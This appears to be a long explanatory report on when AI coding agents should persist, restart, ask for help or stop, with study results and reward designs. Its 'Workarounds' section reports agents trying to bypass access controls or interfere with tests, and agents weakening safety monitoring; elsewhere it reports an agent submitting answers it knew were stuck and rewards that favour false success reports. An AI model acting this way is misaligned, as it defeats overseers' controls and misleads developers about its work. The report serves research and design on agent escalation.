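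Some jobs, such as making the shop's pages load faster, end in a score instead of a pass or a fail. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats each new attempt at such a job as a box that costs money to open. The best policy is to stop once the best score so far reaches the level at which another attempt's expected improvement equals its cost. The paper's method learns that level as it goes, and it matched the quality achieved with a fixed number of attempts while using 15% to 35% fewer attempts. The tests used chatbot replies, which are far shorter than an agent's runs.

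### Re-planning as buying information

Elapsed time alone isn't enough to decide whether to wait or restart. Jain and Vedam describe two kinds of run that look identical to a developer who knows only that they haven't finished. One kind is certain to finish a moment from now, while the other either finishes right at the start or never finishes. The developer should wait for the first kind and restart the second, so she needs a test that tells them apart.

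An agent should run a test if the result could change what it does next and the test is expected to save more time than it takes. Suppose the agent has spent an hour in the payment code and now thinks there is a 40% chance that the fault is in the button. Finishing its search of the payment code would take another 30 minutes, all wasted if the fault is in the button, so the expected waste is 12 minutes. Pressing the button twice and reading the server's log would take 5 minutes and show whether the fault is there, so the agent should do that first. It should skip the test only if the chance that the fault is in the button is below one in six.

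A test has no value for a decision if the agent would do the same thing after every possible result. An agent that reruns all the shop's tests after each small edit, then makes the next edit on its list regardless, learns nothing it will use. Jain and Vedam prove more generally that the value of a progress signal is the amount by which it improves the expected result of the best available action, minus the cost of getting it. They also apply this to summaries of long runs, which can leave out most of the history without loss if they keep the facts that could change the next action.

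Clearing an agent's history doesn't seem to be enough if the agent hasn't learned anything new. Jain and Vedam tried this on four tasks in which Luna kept sending badly formatted commands. After three invalid responses in a row, they cleared the agent's history, kept its files and gave it a short summary of the changes so far. It failed in all 20 attempts, compared with a success rate of 1 in 20 for an unmodified agent, and cost 57% more. These were hard tasks, so the results are weak evidence about easier ones. *AgentRewind* (2026) reports that a system for recovering long runs beat both continuing from the current state and restarting with notes from earlier attempts.

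### When help is worth the interruption

The basic rule also covers asking for help, as long as V measures how much more a success by the agent is worth than asking, on average. Suppose a fix is worth the cost of running the agent for 500 minutes, and the agent can hand the whole fault to the developer. She would succeed 90% of the time, and the time she spent would be worth 240 minutes on the same scale. Asking is therefore worth 0.9 × 500 − 240, or 210 minutes, on average. A success by the agent is worth 290 minutes more than that, so V is 290, and the agent should hand over once the hazard falls below 1 in 290 per minute.

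The table compares this with giving up and with asking a short question that takes 40 minutes' worth of her attention, including the wait. It uses the 20% example and assumes the agent stops working when it asks.

| Alternative to continuing | Expected cost of the alternative | When to switch to it |
|---|---|---|
| Give up | 500 min | minute 162 |
| Hand over the whole fault, 90% success | 290 min | minute 126 |
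| Ask a short question that leads to a fix 56% of the time | 260 min | minute 120 |
| Ask a short question that leads to a fix 90% of the time | 90 min | minute 57 |

The chance that help works matters a lot and is easy to overestimate. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, had two small coding models attempt 257 short programming tasks. The stronger model solved 81% overall, but only 56% of those the weaker model had failed. Similarly, a developer who can fix 90% of faults will probably fix a smaller share of the ones her agent couldn't.

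Help can also make an agent perform worse. Wang and colleagues tested a method in which the model Claude Sonnet 4 advises an agent during its run. The advice raised a weaker agent's success rate from 48% to 52% but lowered a stronger one's from 67% to 63%.

Shaikh's paper develops a theory of when an agent should hand over to a stronger model, called *Bayesian self-escalation*. After each step, the agent updates its estimate B of the chance that it will succeed. Handing over at step t is better than finishing alone if

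B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L

where q is the stronger model's chance of success, γ the cost of handing over, L the cost of a wrong answer, κ the cost of each step and T the last step. Only the steps still to come count, so the formula leaves out sunk costs.

But it also leaves out the option of continuing for a while and asking later. At minute 60 in the shop, the best of the three options is to continue for an hour and hand over the whole fault only if the run still hasn't succeeded, which has an expected loss of about 243 minutes. Handing over immediately has an expected loss of 290 minutes, and continuing for an hour and then giving up has an expected loss of about 385. An agent that compared only those last two options would hand over now.

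Shaikh found the same flaw in a simulation. Using the formula, the weaker model handed over 62% of problems at the first token. A schedule that accounted for later chances to ask handed over only 40% of problems in total, got 96.0% right instead of 93.4%, and used less computing.

The paper proves that the best policy is to hand over whenever B falls below a threshold that may rise or fall during the run. The proof assumes that each step gives independent evidence about the outcome and that the stronger model is equally reliable on every problem. Shaikh acknowledges that the first assumption is false for real models, and the coding results contradict the second.

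Shaikh tested the full schedule only in simulation. The coding test used one fixed threshold, and the weaker model handed 37% of tasks to the stronger one. Together the two models solved 75% of tasks, compared with 62% for the weaker model alone, while generating about the same number of tokens. The test did not involve waiting for a human.

The results also depend on how well the agent estimates its own chances. When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failures look like successes, accuracy fell from 95% to 86%, and the agent asked for help less often. An agent that is confident in a wrong fix has the same problem, and no threshold can solve it.

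### Sharing one busy person

A person may take a while to answer, and several agents may need the same person at once. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that each lack a piece of information and share one person who can supply it. The shop's agent, for example, might need to know whether to refund the affected customers automatically. In each period, an agent can either search old records for the answer or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

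Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. For an agent with no other work left, Wang, Liu and Wang prove that the best policy needs only two thresholds, both of them numbers of failed searches. The agent asks when it reaches the asking threshold. While waiting for a reply, it keeps searching as long as

q(k) × (η + w/a) > c

where q(k) is the chance that the next search succeeds after k failures, η the cost of the person's time to answer, w the cost of each period's delay, a the chance that she is available in a given period, and c the cost of a search. A successful search saves her time and avoids an average wait of 1/a periods.

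In one worked example, the records have a 60% chance of containing the answer, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there. The person is available half the time. If interrupting her is no worse than 1.5 periods of delay, the agent should ask immediately and keep searching until five searches have failed. If interrupting her is as bad as 8 periods of delay, the agent should ask only after three failed searches.

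An agent with other work to do can have reason to ask sooner, because the answer may arrive while it is working. In another example, an agent with nothing else to do should search first, and the person has to answer 50% of the time. With one other piece of work, the agent should ask straight away, and she has to answer 75% of the time. Letting agents withdraw questions can also increase the number she answers while improving the overall outcome. So an agent that asks more often isn't necessarily making worse use of her attention.

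When several agents are waiting for a person to answer their questions, which one the person should answer first depends on all of the agents' tasks. Wang, Liu and Wang show that adding a third task can reverse the order in which the person should answer the other two. They propose a policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and 18% to 31% below that of simple rules such as always asking.

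They also tried the policy with GPT-6.1 Sol agents that chose suppliers, with a script playing the person. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the policy cost 11% less on average than one that ignored the other agents. There were only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely among them. The theory also assumes that answers are always correct, that the agents know all the probabilities, and that they never act on a guess.

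### A procedure for an overrunning agent

1. **Set aside what the run has already cost.** Estimate what a success would be worth now, compared with giving up, starting a fresh run or asking for help. Ignoring sunk costs rests on proof, but the values are a matter of judgment.
2. **Look for anything that rules out success.** If the agent lacks a permission that it can't do without, it should ask or give up immediately, even if it is still within its forecast. This follows from the stopping rule, but recognising a real dead end takes judgment.
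3. **Wait for a milestone if one is close.** If test results are due, compare the expected value of a pass with the cost of waiting. The comparison rests on proof and the chance of a pass on judgment.
4. **Run a cheap test if its result could change the plan.** If the result shows that the approach is wrong, re-plan. Proof supports the principle, while the agent has to judge the odds.
5. **Estimate the chance of success over the next 15 or 30 minutes.** Use past runs that had lasted as long and made similar progress. Continue if that chance, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the expected running cost, then check again at the end of the period. The rule rests on proof and the estimate on data, often from only a handful of runs.
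6. **Restart if this run has gone wrong in a way that a new one probably wouldn't.** Start with an empty history but keep the old edits available. The data supporting this come from a few software tests with mixed results. After two failed runs, it is reasonable to suspect the task, though the exact number is a judgment.
7. **Ask if a person or stronger system is likely to help enough to justify the interruption.** Continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer, and withdraw the question if the answer turns up. Proofs in simplified models support this, but most of the tests are simulations.
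8. **Otherwise, give up and report what the run has established.** Include what the agent ruled out and any edits it left unfinished. This step rests on judgment.

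## What do agents do when they are stuck?

If the shop's agent can't go on without access to the payment company's records, it should ask the developer for access or give up. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents do this. Its test, ImpasseBench, adds obstacles to 102 software repairs that agents can normally attempt without help.

### Twelve obstacles and a marked step

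| Kind of obstacle | Examples | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting barrier (six) | code it may not edit, a full disk, a missing software package | ask for outside help, or stop and report the barrier |
| No way to test (three) | unreadable test files, a damaged Python installation | save the fix and say that it is untested |
| Temporary fault (two) | a command that fails once, a connection that fails twice | try again |
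| Nothing to fix (one) | a reported bug that is already gone | check, then say so |

Because the mixture includes both temporary faults and lasting barriers, an agent that always asks for help at the first error fails on the temporary faults, and one that never stops trying fails on the lasting barriers.

For each lasting barrier, Chen and colleagues listed the evidence an agent must have before concluding that it needs outside help. If an edit is refused, for example, the agent must also have seen that an administrator owns the file, or have tried and failed to change the permissions. If a package is missing, the agent must have tried to install it. A program then searched each run's record for the first step at which the agent had all the required evidence. Continuing fruitlessly after that step counts as over-persistence, and handing the task over before it counts as a premature handoff.

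Some of these rules are arbitrary. A lost connection counts as lasting after three failures in a row, because the temporary fault in this test clears after two. The agents didn't know that, and real outages often last longer than three attempts, so an agent that tries a few more times isn't obviously wrong. The marked step also records only what had appeared in the model's input, and the model may not have drawn the right conclusion from it.

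### Half the models kept going

Chen and colleagues collected 19,371 runs from eight models, with a limit of 80 steps per run. The limit was generous, because agents that met no obstacle or only a temporary one finished within it 98.5% of the time.

When the agents faced a lasting barrier, they gathered enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, on average by about step 7 or 8. They then made 39 more tool calls on average, and used up the whole budget in 33.5% of runs. In every run where they used up the budget, they had already gathered enough evidence.

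The models varied widely around this average. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and two Qwen3-Coder models almost never used up the budget. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 41% of runs, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 49%, Kimi K2.5 in 87% and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 90%. Coding skill doesn't explain the difference, because the four models that stopped in time were the two best and the two worst at the same repairs without obstacles.

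After losing the connection early in a run, Kimi and Haiku each made more than 70 further calls on average. About 79% of Kimi's calls exactly repeated an earlier one, compared with 6% of Haiku's. A harness that checks for repeated commands would therefore catch Kimi quickly but miss Haiku.

The obstacles in ImpasseBench are easier to recognise than most of the ways a run can fail, because an error message often identifies the problem. The models in BAGEN, which were slow to recognise failing runs, had to judge whether their progress would be enough. An agent that can't find the cause of the double charge gets no error message identifying the problem, so the developer shouldn't expect it to recognise by step 8 that it is stuck.

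### Giving agents a way to ask

All the agents could already end a run honestly by marking the work as unverified and explaining why. In a second set of runs, Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the problem to a human and told the agents to use it for lasting problems they couldn't solve themselves.

Among pairs in which both runs gathered enough evidence, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Calls after the marked step fell from 39 to about 17. The agents didn't find the evidence any sooner, so the change came from what they did next. The experiment added the tool and the instruction together, so it can't separate their effects, but a developer can easily add both.

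| Model | Used up budget, without the tool | Used up budget, with the tool | Asked for help, with the tool | Reports with enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 94% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 91% | 87% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | under 1% | 94% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49% | 12% | 82% | 76% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 14% | 82% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 26% | 69% | 60% |
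| Qwen3-Coder 480B | under 1% | under 1% | 49% | 72% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | under 1% | 0% | 20% | 87% |

The tool also led to some premature handoffs. When the connection failed twice and then recovered, agents with the tool handed over in 10 of 816 runs without having written any fix. Nine of the ten were Terra's, and its success rate on temporary faults fell from 70% to 64%, although a drop of that size could be chance.

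All ten handoffs came in runs where the first failed call was a file edit. Terra asked for help in 9 of 15 such runs and in none of the 87 where a command failed first. Terra and Kimi carried on after a failed edit in 14 runs. They produced a fix in all 14, and 8 of the fixes passed the tests. In ten of these 14 runs, the agent never used the editor again and made its changes from the command line. So a rule that an agent must retry the same tool before asking for help would be too narrow.

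The tool caused a premature handoff in about 1% of runs with a temporary connection fault, and kept about 27% of runs with a lasting barrier from using up the budget. It therefore seems worth having unless temporary faults are far more common than lasting barriers or losing a fix would have serious consequences.

The tool made almost no difference when the bug was already gone. Agents responded acceptably in 11% of these runs without it and 12% with it. Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did so without it. The standard is strict, since an agent that finishes the task must both report that the bug is gone and leave the code unchanged. Even so, if a colleague had quietly fixed the double charge that morning, the developer's agent would probably have changed something anyway.

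### Workarounds

Some agents that couldn't legitimately get past a barrier tried to get around it. When agents didn't have the tool for asking, 3.8% of runs with a lasting barrier included at least one attempt to bypass access controls or interfere with the tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash made such attempts in 18% of its runs, and the two Qwen models made none. These figures include attempts that the system refused.

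Every detected attempt came after the marked step, so the agents had enough evidence to stop before they tried anything improper. This timing is not very surprising, because agents usually reached that step within the first tenth of the budget, and an agent has little reason to look for a way around a barrier before it has met one.

The share of runs with such an attempt fell from 3.9% to 0.7% with the tool, again counting only pairs with enough evidence in both runs. Shorter runs must account for some of that drop, since an agent that stops at step 12 can't do anything improper at step 70, but the developer benefits equally whatever the cause.

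In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its own agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and said that over-persistence was one possible explanation.

### Reminding an agent that doesn't ask

Qwen3-Coder 30B used the tool in only a fifth of the runs where it faced a lasting barrier. It usually marked its work as unverified and ended the run. That avoids wasting the budget, but nobody learns what help the model needs.

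Chen and colleagues therefore added a simple monitor to the harness. When the monitor found a combination of errors that suggested the agent was blocked, such as a refused edit and a refused permission change on the same file, it sent the agent a list of the errors as a reminder, along with a partly completed request for help. The agent could still continue without asking for help. If it did ask, a script removed the barrier and the agent resumed with its remaining steps.

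The researchers tried this on 102 new tasks with five kinds of lasting barrier. Requests for help rose from 16% of runs to 43%, and completed repairs rose from 8% to 22%. All of the gain in repairs came from the four barriers that involved files or disk space, where repairs rose from 7 of 408 runs to 85. When the barrier was a lost connection, the monitor stayed silent, because repeated failures don't show whether an outage will last. Repairs in those runs fell slightly, from 32 of 102 to 26.

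The monitor sent no reminders in the 149 runs without an obstacle, so the small difference in success there (49% with the monitor and 50% without) must be chance. Its rules are narrow, though, and would detect a locked file at the shop but not an agent that has spent an hour on the wrong theory.

### What makes a handoff report useful

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra grade 3,149 reports that agents wrote when asking for help. It graded them on four points: what blocked the agent, what it had done so far, what help it needed, and how to tell when work could resume. It judged that 74% contained enough information to act on and that the other 26% needed important clarification.

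Nearly all the reports fully described the barrier, the help needed and the condition for resuming. But 36% left out part of the agent's progress, such as which edits it had saved or whether it had tested them. Of the reports that needed clarification, 97% had this gap.

The form may be part of the reason, because it had fields for the barrier, attempts to get past it, the evidence, the request and the condition for resuming, but none for the state of the work. Chen and colleagues recommend explicitly asking for saved changes, unfinished work and test results.

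If the agent at the shop reports only that the payment company's server refuses access and asks for permission to read last week's transactions, the developer might spend her first half hour repeating its work. A good report would also say that the agent has reproduced the double charge, found nothing wrong in the shop's own code and changed no files.

The grades measure completeness, not accuracy, because the judge had only the task and the report. Nobody compared the grades with human ones. Terra also gave its own reports the highest marks of the eight models, although it wasn't shown which model wrote each one.

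### Do agents throw good money after bad?

In the classic 1976 experiment on escalation of commitment, the psychologist Barry Staw had some people choose which of a company's two divisions should get its research money, while others took over a choice already made. Everyone then learned how the choice had turned out and divided a further sum between the two divisions. People put the most new money into a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

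*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's model o4-mini and found the opposite. Given $20 million to divide after a bad result, the model put an average of $4.65 million into the failing division if it had made the original choice, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. After a good result, it put in about $14 million in both cases. As an adviser, it never endorsed an executive's plan to put more money into a division that had done badly.

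Two other set-ups used two copies of the model. The copies favoured the failing division in 99% of trials when they discussed the decision as equals, and in 46% when one advised and the other decided. These figures should be treated with caution, because Barkett and colleagues also give 99% and 46% as the average share of the money that went to one division. Those shares would make the overall average about 73%, but they report it as 49%.

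In the last set-up, the model played an executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. His stock options depended on it, his job was at risk, and he was going through a divorce while paying a child's college tuition. The model gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. This shows that a prompt can produce the behaviour, but not that past spending caused it. An executive whose options depend on a division has a selfish reason to fund it even if he has never funded it before. The experiment also had no comparison group without the personal pressures.

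Later tests of other models had mixed results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in the open model gpt-oss-120B, and cites another study that found weak or negligible effects in eight models. But *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 stuck with its goals more than people did in a game about filling fishing nets, while Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much like people. Some persistence was sensible because changing goals in the game meant losing progress.

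In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) ran the test that most closely resembles an agent's work. They had agents answer questions about fictional people and organisations by searching a small collection of documents. Some agents began with a record of ten searches along a trail that led nowhere, while others began with an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Xiao and Yu then checked whether each agent ever found the productive trail.

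The dead-end record made eight of the nine models less likely to reach the productive trail. Qwen3-Next reached it in 87% of runs after irrelevant searches and in 23.5% after the dead end. The effect was much smaller for newer models: 15 percentage points for Claude Opus 5, 8 for Sonnet 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. No study here covers the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

Telling the agent that somebody else had done the earlier work made no detectable difference. Psychologists usually say that people persist because they want to justify their own choices, and this result is evidence against that explanation for agents. A simpler explanation is that a model tends to continue the kind of text it has been reading. The instruction to continue from where it had left off may have added to this. When agents reached the dead end themselves, those that went on to make a normal search usually switched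 trails, although many runs ended before that point.

The risk for the developer therefore comes more from what the record contains than from how much the agent has spent. A second agent won't help much if it reads the same record. Starting with an empty history should help more, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that a written summary led new runs to repeat the old run's mistaken reasoning.

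### Asking and interrupting in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes Claude Code use with a user present and measures *turns*. A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when Claude finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts, so one task may take several turns.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026. That cutoff rose steadily instead of jumping with each new model, which suggests that users' growing trust and ambition also contributed. An agent that worked for an hour without stopping, like the one at the shop, was extremely rare in that period, though the cutoff has probably changed since.

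Users who had completed about ten sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Experienced users also let Claude act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. They seem to have moved from checking every action to watching and stepping in.

On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table lists the most common reasons why Claude stopped and why users interrupted it.

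| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
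| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

If the 17% applies equally to new and experienced users, both groups stopped Claude in roughly one turn in a hundred because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. When Claude itself stopped, only the 12% of cases that concerned missing access closely resemble the lasting barriers in ImpasseBench. Most of the others were about what the user wanted.

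Claude may ask readily in Claude Code because Anthropic trains it to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. A clear task with a locked file isn't ambiguous, which may explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 used up its budget in 90% of blocked runs in ImpasseBench. Claude Code users were also there to answer. Anthropic adds that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features may prompt some of the questions. The data count how often Claude asked without measuring how often asking was the right choice.

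### What developers want a blocked agent to do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have published rules for how their models should behave, and the rules differ in how they treat the drawbacks of waiting for a human.

Anthropic acknowledges in Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, that waiting for human input can waste a lot of time on a long task. It wants Claude to reduce these delays, for example by sending a question and doing other work in the meantime, or by making choices that are easy to see and undo. Pausing is more likely to be worth the delay when the next action is destructive. If Claude can't find a legitimate way to do the task, it may say so, and Anthropic prefers this to Claude bypassing a safeguard.

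OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on agreement in advance. The user and the agent should have a shared understanding of what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable, when it must pause for approval, and at what time or under what condition it stops unless the user renews its permission. Within those limits, the agent weighs the harm a wrong assumption could do against the disruption of interrupting the user. An overrun could be one of the agreed stopping points.

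Microsoft's draft code of conduct, published in September 2026, is the strictest. It ranks human control above finishing the task and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, so hours of waiting could never justify a workaround. At publication, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

Suppose the shop's agent discovers at nine in the evening, after the developer has gone home, that it needs the payment records. None of the three documents would let it access the records without permission. Under Anthropic's approach, it would send her a question and spend the night on something useful, such as a test that reproduces the double charge. Under OpenAI's, how long it may keep working depends on what she agreed to before she left. Under Microsoft's, it should leave the fault unfixed if nobody grants access by morning.

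## How can good escalation be trained and tested?

Published rules for blocked agents have little effect if training rewards the opposite behaviour. Suppose a developer trains an agent by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a working fix and 0 for anything else. An agent that discovers at minute 12 that it has no access to the payment records, and says so, scores 0. An agent that retries for three hours and fails also scores 0, as does one that reports a fix that doesn't work. Continuing therefore never scores worse than stopping, and its expected score is higher if there is any chance of success. If the grading tests sometimes pass a broken fix, falsely reporting success also has a higher expected score than stopping honestly.

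Adding impossible tasks to training doesn't help by itself. Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task and reinforce the better ones. If every attempt scores 0, there is no better attempt to reinforce.

Models trained on success alone rarely ask for clarification. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a model that received no extra reward for asking sought clarification on only 9% of ambiguous questions. For *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which every route to success is blocked, but left them out of the main test because existing graders give no credit for stopping correctly. They also chose not to reward stopping in training because they feared that agents would stop too early.

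### A reward with four terms

A reward can take account of what the developer at the shop cares about without paying the agent to stop:

R = V·s − c·t − a·q − f·x

Here s is 1 if the run produces a working fix, t is the running time in minutes, q is the number of questions, and x is 1 if the agent reports a fix that doesn't work. With the earlier figures, all measured in minutes of running cost, V is 500, c is 1, a is 40 and f is 100. An honest stop at minute 12 now scores −12, three hours of useless retries score −180, and a false report at minute 12 scores −112.

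Suppose the agent faces 100 faults. It can fix 60 alone in 40 minutes each. Another 20 also take 40 minutes each but need one fact from the developer, and the last 20 are impossible to fix. An agent that never asks or stops works until a three-hour limit on each of the last 40 faults. An agent that stops on impossible faults does so after 10 minutes. The table gives the average reward per fault under four sets of weights.

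| Behaviour | Weights that match her costs | Success only | Each question earns 20 | Running time charged at 15 times its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks or stops | 204 | 300 | 204 | −1,140 |
| Asks about every fault | 326 | 400 | 386 | −150 |
| Gives up immediately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks or stops only when it should | 358 | 400 | 370 | −118 |

Good judgment scores higher than the alternatives only in the first column. When only success counts, asking about every fault scores equally well, because there is no penalty for questions. When each question earns a small bonus, asking about every fault scores highest, and asking several questions per fault would score even higher. When the penalty for running time is too large, giving up immediately scores highest.

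A flat bonus for stopping also makes the agent give up too early. If the agent can collect a bonus b whenever it stops, success is worth only V − b more than stopping. On a hard fault with a 20% chance of success in another hour, the agent should continue only if 0.2 × (500 − b) is more than 60, so any bonus above 200 makes it give up. Davidov and colleagues' method uses a fixed reward for stopping in this way, to adjust how often the model gives up.

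The penalty for false reports also needs care. With these weights, an agent that must either report its fix as complete or discard it should report any fix with more than a one in six chance of working. It would be better to let the agent submit a fix marked "untested". If checking that fix takes the developer 20 minutes, the agent should report a fix as complete only when it is at least 80% sure that it works. Below that, the expected penalty is more than 20, since it equals 100 × (1 − p), where p is the chance that the fix works.

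To apply the penalty, the trainer has to know whether the agent's claim is true. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes comparing the claim with a second, independent grading, so that a grading error doesn't count as a lie.

The four terms together are a proposal. Published experiments have tested parts of it, mostly on short tasks.

### What happens when the weights change

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a small model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. On unanswerable questions, the model received a reward of 0.3 for saying "I don't know" and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. On answerable questions, it received 1 for a correct answer and a penalty for wrongly giving up, which the researchers varied.

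| Training | Wrongly gave up on answerable questions | Correct answers to answerable questions | Correctly gave up on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19% | 49% | 9% |
| No penalty for wrongly giving up | 36% | 46% | 82% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 23% | 57% | 64% |
| Penalty of 1 | 20% | 57% | 68% |
| No unanswerable questions in training | 0.5% | 68% | 4% |

Without the penalty, the model gave up on more than a third of the questions it could have tried. Without unanswerable questions, it almost never gave up. It answered more of the answerable questions correctly, but it also tried to answer nearly all of the unanswerable ones.

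On an answerable question, this reward gives 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for "I don't know", so a model that can't work out the answer does better by guessing. This flaw would matter more for an agent. Trained with the same reward values, the shop's agent would learn to hand in a wrong fix instead of admitting that it had failed to repair a fixable fault.

*RLVP* (2026) found that training with penalties for bad steps but no reward for success reduced task success to zero every time, because an agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing.

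For questions, *PACT* (2026) gives a simple reward for robots that help people. Correctly working alone earns 1, a necessary question earns 1 − c, an unnecessary one earns −c, and failing to ask when necessary earns −1. If q is the chance that help is needed, asking earns q − c on average and not asking earns 1 − 2q. The robot should therefore ask when

q > (1 + c)/3

With c at 0.2, the robot should ask only when the chance is above 40%. Even with no penalty for asking, it shouldn't ask when the chance is below a third, because it would lose the reward for working alone.

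A fixed penalty for asking questions can't suit both a developer at her desk and one who is asleep. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the size of the penalty in the model's prompt. The reward was accuracy minus a penalty for each question and for each word of the answer, and the penalties varied during training. The trained model adapted to penalties it had never seen, while models given the penalties in their prompts without this training mostly failed to adapt. The tasks were short question-and-answer conversations, but an agent's harness could put a penalty for interruptions in the prompt in the same way.

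### HiL-Bench: noticing that something is missing

HiL-Bench, from the data company Scale AI, tests whether agents ask when they lack information that they can't find or guess. It appeared in April 2026 in a paper by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*

The researchers took 150 software tasks and 150 database questions that leading models could usually solve, and human annotators created three to five gaps in each. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, such as how short a racing car's pit stop must be to count as "quick", 36% are ambiguous requests, and 22% are contradictions. Agents have a tool for asking a human, but another language model answers in the human's place. It gives the stored answer if the question targets one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

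Most gaps become visible only after the agent starts work. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database questions when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. An agent that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

With all the information supplied, the four main models solved 75% to 89% of tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to judge for themselves when to ask, they solved 4% to 24%.

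| Model | Database: full information | Database: must ask | Software: full information | Software: must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The fall is steep partly because an agent must fill every gap to pass. If an agent finds each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, it finds all four in 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it finds all four at least once 36% of the time, close to the 39% that Opus scored on database questions. Newer models did only slightly better overall, with 29% for GPT-5.5 and 27% for Claude Opus 4.7, though both are well behind today's best.

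The models failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom noticed the gaps and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Gemini asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad. Opus sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. A model rewarded only for success gains nothing by reporting that it is stuck.

To score the questions themselves, Trinh and colleagues use *Ask-F1*. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that are relevant, and recall is the share of gaps that it fills. The score is

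Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that fills four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. An agent that never asks scores 0.

Ask-F1 prevents an agent from scoring well by asking about everything, but it doesn't reflect how much each mistake matters in a particular workplace. Suppose a task has four gaps that an agent can fill with four questions. Adding one useless question lowers its score from 100% to 89%, and leaving out one necessary question lowers it to 86%. At the shop, the useless question takes 40 minutes of the developer's time, while leaving out the necessary one may lose her a fix worth 500 minutes. Every HiL-Bench task contains gaps, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent would avoid interrupting her when it had everything it needed.

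### Training a model to ask

Trinh and colleagues then trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask better questions. They gave it a reward of 0.3 for each question aimed at a gap, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. They trained separate copies on 120 database tasks or on 120 software tasks.

On 30 new tasks of each kind, precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all improved. The copy trained only on database tasks also asked better questions on software tasks, and the copy trained only on software tasks asked better questions on database tasks, although these gains were smaller. The missing information looks quite different in the two kinds of task, so this is good evidence that the model learned something general about noticing when information is missing. With only 30 test tasks of each kind, the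 size of the improvement is uncertain.

The reward strongly favors asking questions. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one adds 0.3 plus a quarter of the final reward, or 0.55 in all. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of finding a gap is above about 15%. The reward also has no term for solving the task, so an agent that asked all the right questions and then did no work would still get the full reward. This did no apparent harm here because filling the gaps was the main difficulty. For the shop's agent, a trainer would need to combine the reward for questions with terms for success and running time, a combination this experiment didn't test.

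*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that a small trained model clarified software tasks as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions, although it asked them all before the work began.

### Telling the agent the odds

These decisions can also be improved without training. In *Calibrate-Then-Act* (February 2026), Ding, Tomlin and Durrett gave a model the costs and explicit estimates of the relevant probabilities before it acted.

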